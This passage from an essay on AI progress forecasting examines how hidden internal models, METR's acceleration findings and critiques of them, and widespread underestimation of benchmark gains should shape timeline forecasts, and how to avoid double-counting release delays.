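The group warns that it wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. A bigger weakness is the forecasts' dependence on METR's report, which influenced them more than anything else did. *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026) recounts that METR acknowledged the public had to rely on its judgement more than was desirable. If METR is wrong about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, readers of the public version have little chance of finding the mistake.

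Kokotajlo's forecast moved by a year or more, several times the shift that correcting for a four-month delay would produce. Most of the change comes from a new view of how strongly AI feeds back into research. Forecasters who only shift the public capability curve earlier leave out this feedback.

### Forecasters who were unsurprised or unconvinced

The companies had been saying much the same thing for some time, so Mowshowitz made only minor updates and was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, had not expected it. On this view, anyone who made a large revision in November had earlier failed to believe the companies' public statements. That is partly fair, given the figure of 1.5 from September. But companies have reasons to exaggerate or understate, so an outside check is better evidence than another announcement.

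Others thought the November evidence justified a smaller revision, or none. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that data OpenAI published that month on its own research count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so a large effect from AI should be visible there too. Researchers' use of AI tokens had risen by about 900% since July, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is a problem for anyone who expects the same acceleration everywhere, but it is not decisive, because a fixed supply of computing power would limit the number of experiments even if AI helped researchers choose better ones.

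METR's later report on OpenAI, published on 24 November, met a similar objection. The report found a sudden improvement in how well OpenAI's models predict text. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks METR should have considered this explanation, but doesn't claim it is certainly right. If it is right, an attentive outsider could have anticipated much of what the internal data showed.

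Naam's comparison with real work suggests a much longer wait than the AI Futures Project expects. The benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own tasks. That is a gap of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and Naam finds that it is widening. Hidden models can't easily explain the gap, because the real-work figures come from inside the companies. Redwood Research had estimated a much smaller one, with horizons on METR's suite only two or three times as long as on randomly chosen company tasks. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Redwood's is for 50% success and Naam's is for 80%, but their disagreement matters more for a forecast of automated research than the exact length of the delay does.

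### Why forecasts were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
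| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most others) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming test) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

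Most of these questions provide no evidence that unreleased models caused the forecast errors. The benchmark results and METR's chart mainly cover released models, and revenue comes from products on sale. A steady delay before release would not have made any of these forecasts too low, because the trends that people extended already included that delay.

The misses are also too large for hidden models alone to explain. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they had already reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years early. Forecasters also knew, or could have known, that stronger hidden models existed, since Todd joined the forecasting panel in August 2025, a month after OpenAI announced its olympiad result from an unreleased model.

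Todd's own explanation is simpler. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster one continued. Todd also misread percentages. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so people who expect scores to rise by the same number of points each year guess far too low.

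One question, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, did allow unreleased models to count. The median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and a delay of a few months explains almost none of that gap.

The best evidence that inside knowledge helps is that company leaders, who had seen the internal models, were only slightly too optimistic in their forecasts. Todd found that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. But leaders also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and because progress was fast in this period, optimistic forecasts would have been fairly accurate even without inside knowledge. A fairer test would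 give internal scores to only some members of a forecasting panel.

At least one forecast was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they raised to 75% in July. Their group found in November that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the same scenario. The two findings are compatible because the November one concerns how much AI speeds up research, while the earlier grade covers a broad set of public measures.

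### Correcting twice

Forecasters who correct for hidden models can easily count the same delay twice. They can apply it to the starting level or to the date, but not to both. In the 160-hour example, a four-month delay raises the estimate of today's horizon from 40 hours to 86. From there, the internal frontier reaches 160 hours in late February 2027. A forecaster who also subtracts four months from that date gets October 2026, which is before the forecast began.

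Dividing the public doubling time of 3.6 months by METR's figure of 1.9 would be the same mistake, because the public doubling time already reflects much of the acceleration behind that figure. At the resulting doubling time of 1.9 months, the horizon would grow about 80-fold in a year instead of tenfold.

Before making any correction, it helps to check which models each input reflects.

| Input | Models behind it | Correction for a question about the best existing model |
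|---|---|---|
| METR's chart and Epoch's ECI | released, with few exceptions | add the delay |
| AECI trend in METR's assessment | released and internal | only for time since the newest score |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | often the best internal model | only for time since the survey |
| Company revenue | products on sale | add the delay, plus the time customers take to adopt a model |
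| The AI Futures Project's November dates | speed-up inside Anthropic | none |

Other people's forecasts need the same check. A panel's median may combine forecasts from members who allowed for unreleased models with forecasts from members who didn't consider them. If the full correction is four months and half the panel has already made it, the average date should move only two months earlier. Few forecasters say whether they have made this allowance, so a panel should ask each member for two dates, one for when the public can use a model with a given capability and one for when any such model exists, released or not. The difference is that member's estimate of the release delay, which others can compare with the evidence.
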